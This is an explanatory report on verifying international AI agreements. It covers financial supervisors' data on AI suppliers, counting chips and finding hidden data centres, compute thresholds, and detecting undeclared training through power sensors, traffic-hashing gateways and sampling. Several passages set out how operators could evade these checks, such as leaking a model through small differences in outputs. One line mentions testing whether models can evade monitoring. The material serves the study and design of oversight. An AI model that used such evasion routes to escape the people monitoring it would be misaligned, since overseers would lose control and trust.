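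European supervisors have gone furthest in overseeing technology suppliers. Under a law that took effect in January 2025, EU financial firms must keep a register of their technology contracts, and supervisors can inspect the suppliers they judge critical. The first list of critical suppliers, from November 2025, named 19 companies. It included arms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which sell both cloud services and access to AI models, but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

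### The data that the Financial Stability Board found missing

For its October 2025 report, the Financial Stability Board surveyed its members and received 28 responses, one from an international organisation and the rest from authorities in 19 jurisdictions. Most respondents collected data on how far firms had adopted AI, but fewer than half did so every year and none did so more often. Only a few collected data on whether AI was making firms trade alike.

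No authority had a direct measure of how AI models interact in a market, or any stress-test results on the subject. The FSB therefore suggested indirect indicators:

- the number of firms that use each popular model or source of training data;
- statistical links between the adoption of AI and price swings in particular markets;
- how much trading AI systems carry out without human approval.

The count of firms per model would be the easiest to collect and the most useful across borders. The statistical links would be harder to interpret, because firms might adopt AI in markets that were already volatile. Even the count could be misleading, because firms classify models differently. When firms buy a model and modify it, some report it as a third-party model and others as their own, so two banks with nearly identical systems may appear to have nothing in common.

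Britain has some of the best figures on suppliers. In a 2024 survey cited by the FSB, three companies made up 44 percent of the model suppliers that financial firms named, up from 18 percent in 2022. The top three cloud suppliers accounted for about three-quarters of cloud use. Firms rated only 16 percent of their outside AI applications as highly important to their business, which suggests the failure of one supplier would have been manageable at the time. But these were the firms' own ratings, and AI has advanced a great deal since 2024.

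The FSB's main publication of 2026 was *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), which it drafted at the request of the United States, then president of the G20 group of large economies. The final version, issued on 15 October, contains 12 practices covering topics such as the duties of boards, human oversight and dependence on outside suppliers, according to 日本時事新聞's *金融安定理事会、AI投資を支える債務の急増に懸念 2027年はAI・ステーブルコインを優先* (2026). The law firm Orrick (2026) notes that the FSB did not intend the draft as an international standard or design it for the risks of frontier models. The practices may improve how each bank manages its AI, but supervisors will not learn from them how many banks would sell at once.

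The FSB has also shifted its attention towards hacking. In August its chair, Andrew Bailey, called the cyber risk from frontier AI the "most immediate concern" for the financial system. He urged firms to prepare for disruption that hits many of them at once or hits a technology they share (Martin, 2026, *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'*). Preparing for the loss of a shared supplier would help whether the cause was an attack or an accident. In November the FSB made AI one of its priorities for 2027, and it is due to publish its work programme early that year.

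### Why rivals might cooperate on markets

A government gains little by secretly breaking a rule on safe trading software. If China let its banks use unsafe AI, Chinese savers would probably suffer first, whereas a secret advance in military AI would mainly endanger other countries. China and the United States would also both lose from a global crash. China held nearly $700 billion of American government debt in late 2025, and its exporters depend on customers abroad. Because each country already has reasons to supervise its own markets, neither would need inspections as thorough as a pause in AI development would require.

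China's central bank and finance ministry already sit on the Financial Stability Board (FSB) with the Federal Reserve and the US Treasury. In August 2024, the Treasury and the Chinese central bank exchanged lists of officials to contact in a financial emergency. The FSB has also published a standard format for reporting cyber and operational failures, which could be used to warn of a faulty AI model. However, the FSB's decisions are not binding, so it can only help governments that are willing to cooperate.

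China has accepted American inspection of financial records before. For more than a decade, it refused to let the American audit regulator examine the accounting files of Chinese companies listed in New York. In 2020, Congress passed a law that threatened to remove those companies from American exchanges. The two countries reached an agreement in August 2022, and American inspectors worked in Hong Kong that autumn. In December they reported full access for the first time. China gave way because its companies wanted American investors' money. A request for data on AI trading would offer no comparable reward unless the United States added one.

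### Secret strategies, sanctions and different rules

A trading strategy loses its value when competitors learn it, so firms resist disclosure even to their own governments. In 2015 the CFTC proposed a right to inspect the source code of trading programs without a subpoena. Firms objected that a leak could ruin them, and the agency dropped the plan in 2020. Firms would object far more to a system that gave a Chinese regulator the same access. In China, trading strategies may also be closely tied to the country's most valuable AI research, because the founder of DeepSeek, a leading model developer, also founded the hedge fund High-Flyer. Chinese law forbids companies to give securities records to foreign regulators without official approval.

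The same program could be dangerous in one country and harmless in the other because their market rules differ. An investor who buys a share on a mainland Chinese exchange cannot sell it until the next trading day, and most shares there may not rise or fall by more than 10 percent in a day. These rules would slow the kind of selling seen in 2010, but not in futures, because traders can buy and sell those on the same day. A common limit on trading speed would therefore make little sense, but the two countries might still be able to agree on how to count AI models.

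The separation between the American and Chinese AI industries also weakens the case for joint monitoring. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in China, so the failure of an American model would hit few Chinese banks directly. The shared exposure comes more from Chinese models that anyone can download, which Western firms may run on their own computers without telling the developer. If researchers found a serious flaw in one of these models, supervisors in both countries would want to know which firms used it.

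Sanctions make information about which suppliers banks depend on sensitive. In 2022 the United States and its allies froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves and cut major Russian banks off from SWIFT, the main network for international payment messages. Washington could use a list of Chinese banks' suppliers to see where similar pressure would hurt most, and a Chinese military hacker could use a list of American banks' suppliers to choose a target.

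Governments could reduce this danger by exchanging totals instead of names. Each might report, for example, that more than a quarter of its largest banks depend on one model for trading, and identify the model only if it developed a fault that threatened both countries. They could also give their own firms the same stress test and compare the results. But even totals can reveal too much. If a test showed that a 5 percent fall in share prices would set off a wave of automated selling, a rival who saw the result would know how far it had to push prices down to start one.

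## Counting AI chips and finding data centres

Most plans to limit AI development rely on monitoring compute. Anyone can copy software or share an idea in secret, but a large training run needs thousands of specialised chips, a building to hold them and a lot of electricity. Ansari (2026) argues in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that compute is easier to govern than data or algorithms because outsiders can detect it, suppliers can withhold it, and engineers can measure it. No rival governments have agreed to count each other's chips, but researchers have worked out in some detail how they could.

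Few companies can make AI chips. Nvidia designs most of them, and TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90 percent of the advanced processors inside them. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supply the fast memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. A country would struggle to copy this supply chain in secret.

Large data centres are also conspicuous because they use so much power. Nvidia's H100 chip draws 700 watts, roughly as much as an average American home, and a site with 10,000 of them needs about 10 megawatts. Because chips differ in speed, researchers usually express a site's capacity in H100-equivalents, each of which is about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second.

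### Four verification tasks

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the checking of rules on large-scale AI into four tasks:

- confirm that developers produced their declared models and outputs in the way they reported;
- confirm that the declared models, data and code have the required properties, such as a passing result on a safety test;
- confirm that known data centres have no unreported uses;
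- confirm that nobody has hidden data centres, or large scattered collections of chips, that could break the rules.

Counting chips helps inspectors detect unreported uses, because they cannot account for all the work in a building without knowing how many chips it holds. If a company declares 8,000 chips and describes enough work to keep them busy, its report will seem complete even if another 2,000 are running in the next room. Hidden data centres are a harder problem because inspectors don't know where to go.

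In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) examined eight proposals for controlling AI hardware and found that most of the measures concern chips already under monitoring. Fewer deal with tracking new chips or finding hidden ones. Yet Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as the compute needed for a violation shrinks.

### The limits in MIRI's draft agreement

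The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that considers superintelligence a threat to human survival, published a full draft agreement in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades.

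| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training run below 10²² FLOP | No report or approval needed |
| Training run of 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report, written approval from American and Chinese inspectors, approved techniques only |
| Training run above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
| Group of chips with more capacity than 16 H100s | Allowed only in a declared, monitored data centre |

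The commentary on the draft describes the middle band as needing a report but no approval, which contradicts the article. Existing models have a separate limit because anyone can download many of them, and a developer could otherwise improve one without training a new model from scratch.

The chip limit helps enforce the training limits. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. Running at half their capacity with low-precision arithmetic, they would take about a week to perform 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. Someone with undeclared chips could therefore do a small training run, but a forbidden one would be impractically slow.

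These limits are severe enough that DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024 that took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, would have broken the ban. People could keep using existing models, but companies could not train successors on the same scale. Scher and colleagues call their numbers best guesses and acknowledge that governments lack the political will for such limits.

### From declaration to factory

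Under the draft, each country would have 120 days to find every group of chips above the limit and place it in a declared data centre, one that the country has reported and opened to checks. It would also give a joint technical body a register of the chips' locations, types, quantities, serial numbers and network connections. The country would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would stay on the register until inspectors certified their destruction. Private owners could keep their chips, though some small owners might have to house them in a larger data centre and use them remotely.

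Governments already ask for simpler declarations. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A 2023 US order required developers to report large training runs, until Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025. Ansari points out that these rules rely on developers' own figures and that no government has built an independent technical means of checking them.

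A rival could use a register of chips to target data centres with missiles. Scher and colleagues see this as an advantage, because a government whose data centres are easy to destroy has less reason to cheat, but that government's generals may see it as a reason to refuse. The United States and the Soviet Union exchanged the coordinates of their strategic weapons under the START I treaty of 1991. Unlike those weapons sites, however, data centres also run hospitals' software and companies' chatbots.

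Inspectors would need to check only a random sample of the register's entries against the chips in the racks. If 5 percent of a site's entries are false, a sample of 60 has a 95 percent chance of including at least one false entry (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). If only 1 percent are false, the sample must be about 300 for the same chance. Sampling from the register cannot reveal chips that the owner left off it, so inspectors would also have to pick racks at random and look up their chips in the register. This method needs no new technology, but it takes many people and shows only what was in the building on the day of the inspection.

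Between visits, location checks could reveal whether a chip had moved. A server in a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the server sent the number, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Tests from servers in several cities narrow down where the chip could be. A cheater can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but cannot make it seem closer as long as the key stays secret.

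Brass and Aarne, whom Ansari cites, estimate that a software version would cost less than $1 million over several years, using a few dozen servers. It could show that a chip was still in the right region, but not which of two neighbouring buildings it was in. Owners would also have to install the software, and China distrusts such features in American chips. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged tracking and remote shutdown functions in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors.

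The register would quickly become incomplete unless inspectors also tracked the production of new chips. The draft would have them follow processors and memory through manufacture, packaging, testing and installation. Any plant they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Inspectors could compare a factory's output with the parts it received, much as nuclear inspectors account for uranium. If each chip needs five stacks of memory and a plant has received 500,000 stacks, it should produce about 100,000 chips, minus those that fail testing. The plant would have to explain any large gap.

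Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs, the AI chips it develops with Google, in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Together, these chips had as much computing capacity as 2 million H100s.

Tracking would also have to cover China's own chipmakers. Huawei runs a data centre in Inner Mongolia on its Ascend chips, with an estimated 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. Inspectors in Chinese chip factories would learn how well American export controls were working, so Beijing has a reason to keep them out. Taiwan is another difficulty, because it makes most of the chips but China does not recognise it as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest copying Taiwan's arrangement for nuclear inspections. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it admits inspectors under an agreement with the United States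 and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

### The search for undeclared sites

According to Koopmanschap and Barten, researchers at Epoch AI, an American research group, used public information to count 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and trace 15.7 million to the companies that own them. But they had matched only 15 percent of the chips to specific buildings, partly because they were looking only for large sites. Although governments could trace more, Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that on the order of a million chips might still be unaccounted for.

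Satellites can search a country without its permission. They are best at finding large sites, because the cooling equipment stands out. A data centre with 10,000 H100s may occupy only 2,000 square metres, but it needs cooling towers or large chillers that would be unusual on an ordinary building of that size. Only 3 percent of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same sort of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits into a shipping container.

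In one test, software that looks for data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all those below, though there were only four. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that their estimate of what satellites can find rests on this single analysis. Intelligence agencies may do better.

Electricity records have a similar limit, because AI data centres use a lot of power at a steady rate day and night, but so do aluminium smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. Inspectors could plausibly visit the estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide that draw more than 10 megawatts, but between 10,000 and 30,000 draw more than 0.1 megawatts. Utilities would also have to share their records, and a government hiding a site could falsify them.

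People may be the best source of information about small sites, because someone has to sell the chips, install the cooling and run the machines. Scher and colleagues point out that even a classified programme probably bought its chips through traceable channels at some point. They propose combining sales records with interviews, rewards for whistleblowers and ordinary spying. But a smaller site employs fewer people, and a government can choose workers it trusts.

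Concealment makes it harder to count chips and find data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think a site at the upper end of that range would be difficult to hide.

An imperfect search can still deter cheating. In Gan's main example, a country has no reason to cheat if the chance of exposure within the response window is at least 32 percent. Suppose satellites have a 10 percent chance of revealing a hidden site in that time, power records 10 percent and informants 20 percent. If the three work independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about 35 percent. If the site is too small for satellites or power records to reveal, the chance falls to the 20 percent from informants, which is below the threshold.

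A suspicion is of limited use unless inspectors can visit the building. The draft lets a party request a challenge inspection when it suspects a violation. But a council must approve the inspection by consensus, and its only initial members are the United States and China. Either power could therefore apparently block a search of its own territory, although the other would learn something from the refusal.

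The table shows how ready each method is, based mainly on Ansari's ratings.

| Method | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection and counting | Works now | Takes many people and covers only known sites |
| Customs and sales records | Work now | Often show the owner but not the building |
| Satellite images | Work now above about 10 megawatts | Small sites look ordinary |
| Power records | Work now as a rough guide | Other industries have similar loads |
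| Chip registry and factory tracking | Need engineering but no new science | Require access to every important factory |
| Location checks by signal delay | Need engineering but no new science | Imprecise and dependent on owners' cooperation |
| Tamper-resistant counters in chips | Need research | Could take eight years to develop and spread |

A counter inside each chip would record the number of operations it performed, so inspectors could check a compute limit directly. Chips already contain performance counters, but engineers designed them to find faults, and an owner could alter the readings. A secure version would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. An agreement signed in 2027 would therefore have to rely on inspectors, records and satellites for most of its first decade.

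### The same capability on fewer chips

The number of chips a training run needs depends on its size, the speed of the chips, how much of that speed the developer can use, and how long the run lasts. Take a run of 10²⁶ FLOP on chips that perform 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. They work at 40 percent of that speed for 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds:

10²⁶ ÷ (10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7,776,000) ≈ 32,000 chips

At about a kilowatt per chip, a site with 32,000 chips would draw 32 megawatts, and satellites should find it. The same calculation can be used to estimate how much power a site would draw under other limits.

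| Size of run (FLOP) | Chips needed for 90 days | Approximate power (megawatts) |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 320 | 0.3 |
| 10²⁵ | 3,200 | 3 |
| 10²⁶ | 32,000 | 32 |
| 10²⁷ | 320,000 | 320 |

Proposed compute limits differ by a factor of a thousand. Koopmanschap and Barten list bans that start at 10²⁴ FLOP in MIRI's draft, 10²⁵ in a plan by Al Ramiah and colleagues, and 10²⁷ in plans by Miotti and colleagues and by Aguirre. A site that could exceed the highest limit in 90 days would be easy to see from space, while one that could exceed only the lower limits might look like any other building.

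A lower limit becomes more important as developers improve their algorithms and training data, because they need fewer operations to reach the same capability. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the number of operations needed falls by a factor of three each year. Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), estimate a factor of about six. The next table applies both rates to the 32,000-chip run.

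| Years later | Chips needed if efficiency improves threefold a year | Chips needed if it improves sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32,000 | 32,000 |
| 1 | 10,700 | 5,400 |
| 2 | 3,600 | 900 |
| 3 | 1,200 | 150 |

After about eight months at the sixfold rate, a site could match the original model in 90 days with fewer than 10,000 chips, which is below the size that satellites reliably detect. At the threefold rate, sites would reach this point after 13 months.

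These figures assume that progress continues at a steady rate, that the secret project knows the latest methods, and that its chips get no faster. Faster chips or a longer training run would reduce the numbers further. Half as many chips can do the same work in twice the time, but a longer run gives others more time to find the site. But the calculation covers only the final training run. A real project also needs compute for experiments and failed attempts, unless it can copy a method that someone else has already tested.

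Small errors in the count also become more serious. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips equal to about 16 million H100s were operating at the end of 2025. A register that missed 1 percent of them would leave out the equivalent of 160,000 H100s, enough for five such training runs at once. Two years later, with sixfold annual progress, the same missing chips could support almost 180. Some would have broken down by then, but far too few to offset the gain.

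### Anthropic's disclosure and fixed thresholds

A fixed compute threshold restrains developers less each year as efficiency improves. If a model that needs 10²⁶ FLOP to train today is dangerous, MIRI's proposed ban above 10²⁴ FLOP would initially prevent anyone from building an equivalent. If efficiency improved sixfold each year, a developer could build one within the limit after about two years and seven months, or a little over four years if it improved threefold.

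Anthropic's models show that this is already a problem for existing rules. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on 4 December 2026 by the company's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), gives data on how those models had improved. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports him saying that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that set new performance records. Less than two years earlier, Anthropic had told the business professor Ethan Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶-FLOP model but that future models would be much bigger, according to a passage by Mollick that the software developer Simon Willison (2025) quoted on his blog in March of that year.

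Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said that a training compute threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs alone could miss capable models and had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese report on his remarks. Anthropic had accepted that threshold as a starting point when it supported California's AI safety law of 2025, but since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains its models more efficiently.

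backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called the disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that depend on verifying compute. The post mentions Plan A, a proposal to publish advances in algorithms on the assumption that inspectors monitor every cluster large enough to exploit them. That assumption may fail sooner if frontier models need less compute than people thought. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that "most" models may not include the strongest ones, which could have taken more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Outsiders cannot check this because Anthropic has not published figures for each model.

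The disclosure is weaker evidence against limits on a country's total compute. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, by Josh You of Epoch AI, puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023. A model's final training run can be fairly small, but the research behind it and serving it to customers take enormous numbers of chips. A secret project trying to advance the frontier would probably need far more than the 900 chips in the example, though one trying only to reproduce a two-year-old model might not.

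### Lower thresholds, research limits and capability tests

Regulators could lower the threshold as efficiency improves. MIRI's draft lets the head of the technical body lower it immediately in an emergency for 30 days, after which the United States and China must both agree. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, a limit of 10²⁶ would have to fall to 1.7 × 10²⁵ after one year and 2.8 × 10²⁴ after two to keep pace. Anthropic's proposed tenfold cut would offset about 15 months of progress at that rate.

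Each reduction in the limit brings more universities and small companies under the rules, which raises the cost of enforcement and the number of people who object. It also brings the limit closer to the size at which inspectors can no longer find hidden sites. With sixfold progress each year, the 10²⁶ model in the example could be trained in 90 days on 16 chips after a little over four years, so even MIRI's strict limit on undeclared chips would no longer prevent it.

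Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict research on more efficient algorithms, because they think any tolerable verification system would otherwise last only a few years. Efficiency can also improve in jumps. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind current language models, alone reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, or about two years of progress at the threefold rate. To enforce the restrictions, governments would interview researchers, protect whistleblowers and check that permitted training runs used only approved techniques. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the restricted research.

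Such a ban would be much harder to police than a chip limit, because researchers can test some ideas on a few chips and keep the results in their heads. In the United States, a ban on publishing algorithms would also face a constitutional free-speech challenge. AI models that do research weaken the proposal further because, as Scher and colleagues concede, it is much harder to check what an existing model is working on than whether someone is training a new one. They were less worried about this in August 2025, when models did not obviously seem capable of speeding up AI development much. By late 2026 that was no longer a safe assumption, and McCandlish expects algorithms to improve faster as AI does more of the research.

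Another option is to regulate what models can do, regardless of how much compute was used to train them. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November that developers adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how poorly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. A developer would not exceed a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Loss reflects better algorithms as well as more chips, so a limit based on it would not become outdated the way a FLOP threshold does.

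Kaplan welcomed the idea but warned that loss does not measure the effects of the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Radar Digital reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities. A limit on loss alone could lead developers to rely more on reinforcement learning, which might make their models less safe. Anthropic would instead combine tests of finished models' capabilities, tests of whether they can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI contributes to building its successors.

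Capability tests can make a model look less capable than it is if they allow too little compute. *More compute, more capability*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), finds that agents score better when testers let them use more. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure. Nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained, so test results come too late to prevent training. MIRI chose a compute limit for this reason, although it would have preferred one based on capabilities. Tests also require access to the model, which the owner of a hidden data centre would not give, so an agreement based on capabilities would still need inspectors to look for undeclared chips.

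## Checking what declared data centres are used for

An inspector can't tell from counting chips whether a data centre is running existing models or training a forbidden one, because both jobs use the same hardware. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) compares the problem to uranium enrichment, where the same centrifuges can make reactor fuel or, if they run for longer in a different arrangement, material for a bomb. MIRI's draft agreement would let companies keep running existing models but ban large training runs, so its inspectors would have to tell the two apart. They could look for physical signs of training, or repeat some of the operator's work to check its account of what it ran.

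### How training differs from serving

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. To serve a customer, it runs a forward pass, which predicts the next token from the text so far. Training adds two steps. The backward pass calculates how much each of the model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) contributed to its errors, and takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass. The optimiser update then adjusts the weights.

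The extra steps in training change how much electricity a chip draws from moment to moment. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a sensor around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip and made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other workloads. Their software distinguished between training, serving and other work with 97 percent accuracy, even for models that were new to it. The clearest sign of training was the optimiser update, when the chip briefly draws less power because it is mostly moving data through its memory.

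Training in a large cluster also makes the building's power use rise and fall about once a second, because thousands of chips calculate together and then exchange results. Serving does not produce this cycle. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated a meter on a data centre's main power supply that took at least two readings a second. From five minutes of data, their software detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. Other machinery with a similar cycle can also trigger a detection, because the method detects the cycle rather than the training itself. The method has not yet been tested in a real data centre.

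Inspectors could instead record a chip doing only permitted work and later flag anything that looks different. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tried this on one chip with a small model. The monitor caught all 188 episodes of training hidden in a day of recordings, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. The method depends on a complete and uncorrupted reference recording. When Kimpson left idle periods out of the reference, the alarm stayed on for almost all idle time, so inspectors would at least know that something was wrong. With a corrupted reference, the monitor could miss training without any warning.

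Small error rates become a serious problem when monitoring involves many checks. If every chip produced a false alarm every 8.8 hours, a data centre with 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 an hour. Inspectors would have to ignore isolated alarms and look for alarms from many chips at once. A single meter for the whole building avoids this, but with an error rate of 1 percent for each five-minute period, it would still produce about three false alarms a day.

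Chips also measure their own power use, temperature and memory activity. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used nine of these readings to separate training from other work on nine types of Nvidia chip. Their method was 98.2 percent accurate overall, but accuracy fell as low as 43 percent on the hardest disguised work. The readings pass through software that the operator controls, so a rival government could rely on them only if the hardware protected them from tampering.

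None of these sensors can show whether a particular training run is allowed, because a permitted safety experiment and a forbidden frontier model both need backward passes and optimiser updates. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also finds the number of chips in use an unreliable guide, and rates the feasibility of that test as low for agreements between states.

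### One check from start to finish

To learn which model ran and what it did, inspectors need to check the operator's records. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, describe a way to do this for data centres that serve language models to outside customers:

1. Every cable between the cluster and the outside world passes through a gateway, which copies the data that enters and leaves.
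2. The gateway turns each batch of data into a hash, a short code that changes completely if anyone alters the data. It sends the hashes to the inspectors, and the operator keeps the data.
3. Later, the inspectors pick some hashes at random, and the operator must produce the prompts and answers behind them.
4. A separate, trusted cluster runs the declared model on the same prompts and computes the hashes again. If they match the originals, the declared work really did produce the data.

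The hashes let inspectors detect whether an operator has later swapped a suspicious record for an innocent one, because the new record would have a different hash. Inspectors cannot work backwards from a hash to a customer's text.

Suppose each hash covers 150 packets of data, with one token in each packet. If the first answer has 120 tokens and the second has 70, the first hash covers the whole of the first answer and 30 tokens of the second. An inspector who challenges that hash must therefore have both prompts run again. Covering more packets with each hash reduces the number of hashes to store but increases the work to repeat when one is challenged.

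Rerunning declared work and getting the same answers proves that the work took place, but not that the chips did nothing else. Inspectors also have to compare the total verified work with what the chips could have done. Suppose a site has 1,000 chips that can each produce 2,000 tokens a second, and its verified answers come to 1.2 million tokens a second. That leaves 40 percent of the site's capacity unexplained. This capacity may have been idle, which power meters could help to confirm. Baker and colleagues propose combining repeated computation with power measurements in this way.

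### How many samples are enough

Repeating all of a data centre's work would be very expensive, but inspectors can test a random sample, as they would with the entries in a chip register. If a share *f* of the records is false and the inspectors choose *n* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If 2 percent of the records are false, a random sample of 100 has an 87 percent chance of including at least one false record (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰), and a sample of 200 has a 98 percent chance.

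| Share of records that are false | Samples needed for a 95 percent chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 10 percent | 29 |
| 1 percent | 299 |
| 0.1 percent | 2,995 |
| 0.01 percent | 29,956 |

The number of records inspectors need to test depends on the share that are false, so a data centre that handles ten times as much traffic does not need more tests. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that if one record in a thousand were false, testing 3,200 records, or about nine a day for a year, would have a 96 percent chance of exposing at least one of the false ones. This assumes that inspectors recognise every false record they test. If they recognised only half, they would need to test about twice as many.

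False records are hard to recognise because AI computations rarely repeat exactly. Chips round off numbers, so the result depends slightly on the order in which they add them, and that order can change with the number of customers using the system at the time. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a model gave 80 different answers to the same prompt in 1,000 attempts, even though it was set to always choose the most likely token.

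Models usually choose tokens partly at random. If the operator shares the starting number for its random choices, more than 98 percent of tokens match when someone else repeats the computation. Karvonen and colleagues then check whether the remaining differences are small enough to come from rounding. With 300 tokens, they could reliably tell when an operator had replaced the declared model with a compressed version. The check also takes less computing time than generating the answer, because a chip can process a finished answer all at once, often three to five times faster than it could write one.

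A zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically that a computation was correct without revealing anything about the data. Such proofs would remove the need to repeat computations, but they are far too slow to use in practice. One system that Karvonen and colleagues cite needs about 44 minutes for each token from a small model, so proving a 2,000-token answer would take about two months.

Inspectors can check training in a similar way. In Shavit's design, each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the weights in its memory, and the developer keeps a transcript of the training run, including the data, settings and intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors examine a random sample of chips and check that retraining from the transcript would produce the saved weights. The design needs secure logging on the chips, which many older chips cannot provide.

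### What the gateway would cost and what it would miss

Two rivals can use a gateway only if neither has to trust a device that the other controls. Cankaya and colleagues rely on passive splitters, simple optical parts that divide the light in a fibre-optic cable and give each side a copy of the signal. The operator can then check that only hashes reach the inspectors, and the inspectors can check that the gateway handles traffic as agreed. When the gateway needs random numbers, each side commits to a number before it sees the other's, and the gateway combines the two. The gateway also standardises the timing and technical labels of outgoing data, which makes it harder to hide messages there.

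The design exists only on paper and in a software simulation, and hostile experts have not tried to defeat it. The simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, while a single cable at the edge of a data centre typically carries 100 gigabits a second, about 2,500 times as much. Commercial network equipment already works at that speed, so the gap is probably an engineering problem. Cankaya and colleagues expect a small team to need a few months to produce a demonstration.

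A data centre with 100,000 chips could send out 200 million tokens a second, each in a package of about 200 bytes. Storing a year of this traffic would take about 1.26 million terabytes. The hard drives would cost an estimated €22.5 million at early 2026 prices, less than 1 percent of the cost of such a data centre. The estimate assumes very wasteful storage, so the real figure could be much lower. However, the estimate excludes the cost of the verification cluster, the inspectors and building security.

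The gateway checks only what leaves the cluster. An operator could still train a forbidden model inside, but the gateway is meant to stop that model from getting out unnoticed. This protection is incomplete because the repeated computation tolerates small differences, which an operator could use to hide undeclared information in the answers. In the worst case Cankaya and colleagues consider, a site with 200,000 chips could leak a very large model in under three days. They regard this leakage as the most important remaining weakness. The remedy is to make AI computations exactly repeatable, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek published software for this in April 2026. The design also assumes that the data centre has no other link to the outside, and inspectors would have to monitor the building to ensure this.

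### Chips, network devices and people

The table compares the main methods.

| Method | Readiness | What it could expose | What both sides must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features built into chips | Some exist; new ones are years away | Almost anything on the chip | The chip's designers and manufacturers |
| Network devices added later | Designs and simulations | All traffic, though inspectors receive only hashes | The device and the security of the building |
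| Power sensors added later | Tests on single chips and simulations | The type and timing of work | The sensor and its installation |
| Inspectors and whistleblowers | Ready now | Whatever people see or know | The people |

Some leading chips already offer confidential computing, which keeps data hidden while a chip works on it and certifies which program the chip ran. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, think governments could use it fairly soon to check part of the world's compute. New chip features would take much longer and would be harder to trust. Nobody can examine the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it, so China would have to trust that Nvidia had hidden nothing in its chips, and the United States would have to trust Huawei in the same way.

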